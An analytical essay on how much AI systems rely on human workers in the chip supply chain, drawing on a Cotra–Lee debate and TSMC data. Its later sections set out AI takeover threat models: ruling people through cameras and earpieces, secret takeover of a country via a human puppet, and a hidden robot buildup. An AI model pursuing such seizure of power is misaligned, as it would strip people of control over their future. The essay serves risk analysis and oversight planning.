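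According to TSMC, it shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, while its staff grew by about 8% to more than 90,000. The number of employees per wafer therefore fell by about 7%. At that rate it would take more than nine years to halve, and total staff would keep growing as long as output grew faster than wafers per employee. This is only a rough guide to how fast TSMC's need for people is falling, because it covers one year and the staff count includes researchers and people hired for plants that have not opened. Still, for Cotra's forecast to come true, automation would have to move much faster.

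Companies have a reason to speed up automation. When Clara Collier, who chaired the Asterisk debate, suggested that automated chip plants would be hugely profitable, Lee asked whether a lack of workers was really limiting production. It may soon be, since the consultancy McKinsey projects that the Asia-Pacific region will be short of more than 200,000 engineers by 2030, according to t.media.

### A chip industry with no staff

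Lee's best argument is a thought experiment in which everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

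TSMC's record fits this picture. Only 2.9% of its employees left in 2025, a tiny fraction of the turnover in Amazon's warehouses. High pay is one reason people stay, but a company that could train replacements in days would have less need to pay so much. TSMC sent thousands of employees to its new plant in Arizona, which was in high-volume production with good yields by the end of 2024. So the knowledge can move to a new country within a few years, at least when people who have it move too.

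Cotra gives two answers. First, AI systems will already have learned the unwritten knowledge, because automating the work of those Taiwanese engineers is profitable and companies will train AI to do it. Second, future AI will be good at learning unfamiliar work. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

The first answer is stronger for chip plants than for the rest of the chain. Samsung has built a platform that shares production-line data with its equipment suppliers in real time, according to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). An AI can learn some of what engineers know from data like this. But a small firm that makes one obscure chemical may have no reason to pay for such a platform. Collier raised that problem, and Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would take over such jobs at about the same time, much as language models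 learned to write essays and code at about the same time.

The second answer must account for slow experiments. An advanced wafer typically spends around three months in the plant, so an AI that needed 20 complete attempts, each based on the results of the last, would take about five years. It could shorten this by testing single steps and trying many settings at once, as engineers already do.

Lee's thought experiment also removes everyone on the same day. It is a good argument that an AI wouldn't survive sudden human extinction, but a weaker one if the AI has first spent ten years working beside the engineers and recording what they do.

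### Cameras and earpieces

Long before AI could do without people, it might need far fewer of them, and their skills might matter less. In the Asterisk debate, Cotra describes a population of AIs that relies on people for unskilled physical work and directs them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AIs are fully self-sufficient, though he doubts people would put up with it.

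Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of workers could one day be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of workers because the work is spread out. If the supply chain needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the job that the robots cannot. He adds that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

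A simple calculation illustrates Lee's point about distance. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. If each of the 394 sites on Globaia's map needed ten people at all times, the total would be 19,700, close to Cotra's figure. But the map leaves out most power lines, roads and minor suppliers. With 10,000 sites the total would be 500,000, and it would take 200,000 sites to reach ten million. The workers would also need food, housing and medicine, which other people now provide. The two forecasts therefore depend largely on how many sites an AI economy would have to keep running, and an AI concerned only with its own survival could abandon many of them.

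Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls, because a small workforce is much easier to control. Paying 1,000 people $1 million a year each would cost an AI $1 billion a year, while paying ten million people that much would cost $10 trillion. For comparison, TSMC spends about $12 billion a year on its staff, based on the average of $136,000 in TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*.

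### Ruling people it cannot do without

Dependence on people gives an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but a much weaker reason not to seize power, because rulers have always depended on the people they rule. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin writes that an AI could become the world's only ruler without any robots, by enslaving people. It would need its own robotic infrastructure only to rule a world without people.

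Coefficient Giving takes a stronger position in a research note on robotics, describing self-sufficiency as a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover and crediting the argument to Cotra. But in her post, Cotra says only that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person. She finds it plausible that they could take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Coefficient Giving's reason is that an AI that harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. That is true if it kills them, but a ruler can take away people's power to decide their future and still keep them fed and working.

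The usual reply is that people can refuse to work for a ruler that depends on them. Turchin notes that an AI confined to a few data centres would be exposed to sabotage, power cuts and air strikes. AI Impacts adds that winning over everyone with the necessary skills, across many countries, would be much harder than winning over a chosen few. However, striking workers who cut off the AI's electricity could also cut off hospitals and water pumps, unless they could disconnect only the data centres. They would also have to act together and know that an AI was in charge.

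An AI could use the time before a strike to become less dependent on its workers, as employers do. A TechNews headline presents Samsung's plan for plants without workers as a way to end the leverage that union strikes give workers over the company. That is TechNews's interpretation, but employers do have this incentive, and a ruler that feared its workers would have an even stronger one.

In Turchin's scenario, an AI secretly takes over one country through a human puppet, builds robots that build more robots, and only then attacks everyone else. He thinks this buildup might take about a year, and that chip plants would be the main difficulty. That looks too fast. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona plant by the time of its 2025 annual report, but did not expect high-volume production until the second half of 2027. Turchin also thinks the robot economy would have to grow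 to about the size of today's world economy, which would be hard to hide. The AI would be most exposed to attack during the years of buildup.

People would still have some bargaining power when AI first became able to survive without them. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of an industry into three milestones. At adequacy, machines can barely keep producing without people, though output would collapse if the people left. At parity, losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. An AI that wanted to grow quickly would have a practical reason to keep people until supremacy, even though it could survive without them much earlier.

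Coefficient Giving asks whether people could deliberately make AI more reliant on them. They could start with the 32 chokepoints on Globaia's map, since keeping human staff at a few of them would cost much less than stopping automation everywhere. This would work only while the AI had no other supplier and no large stock of spare parts. The companies at those chokepoints would also have to turn down profitable automation, and at least one large chipmaker has already set up a team to pursue it.
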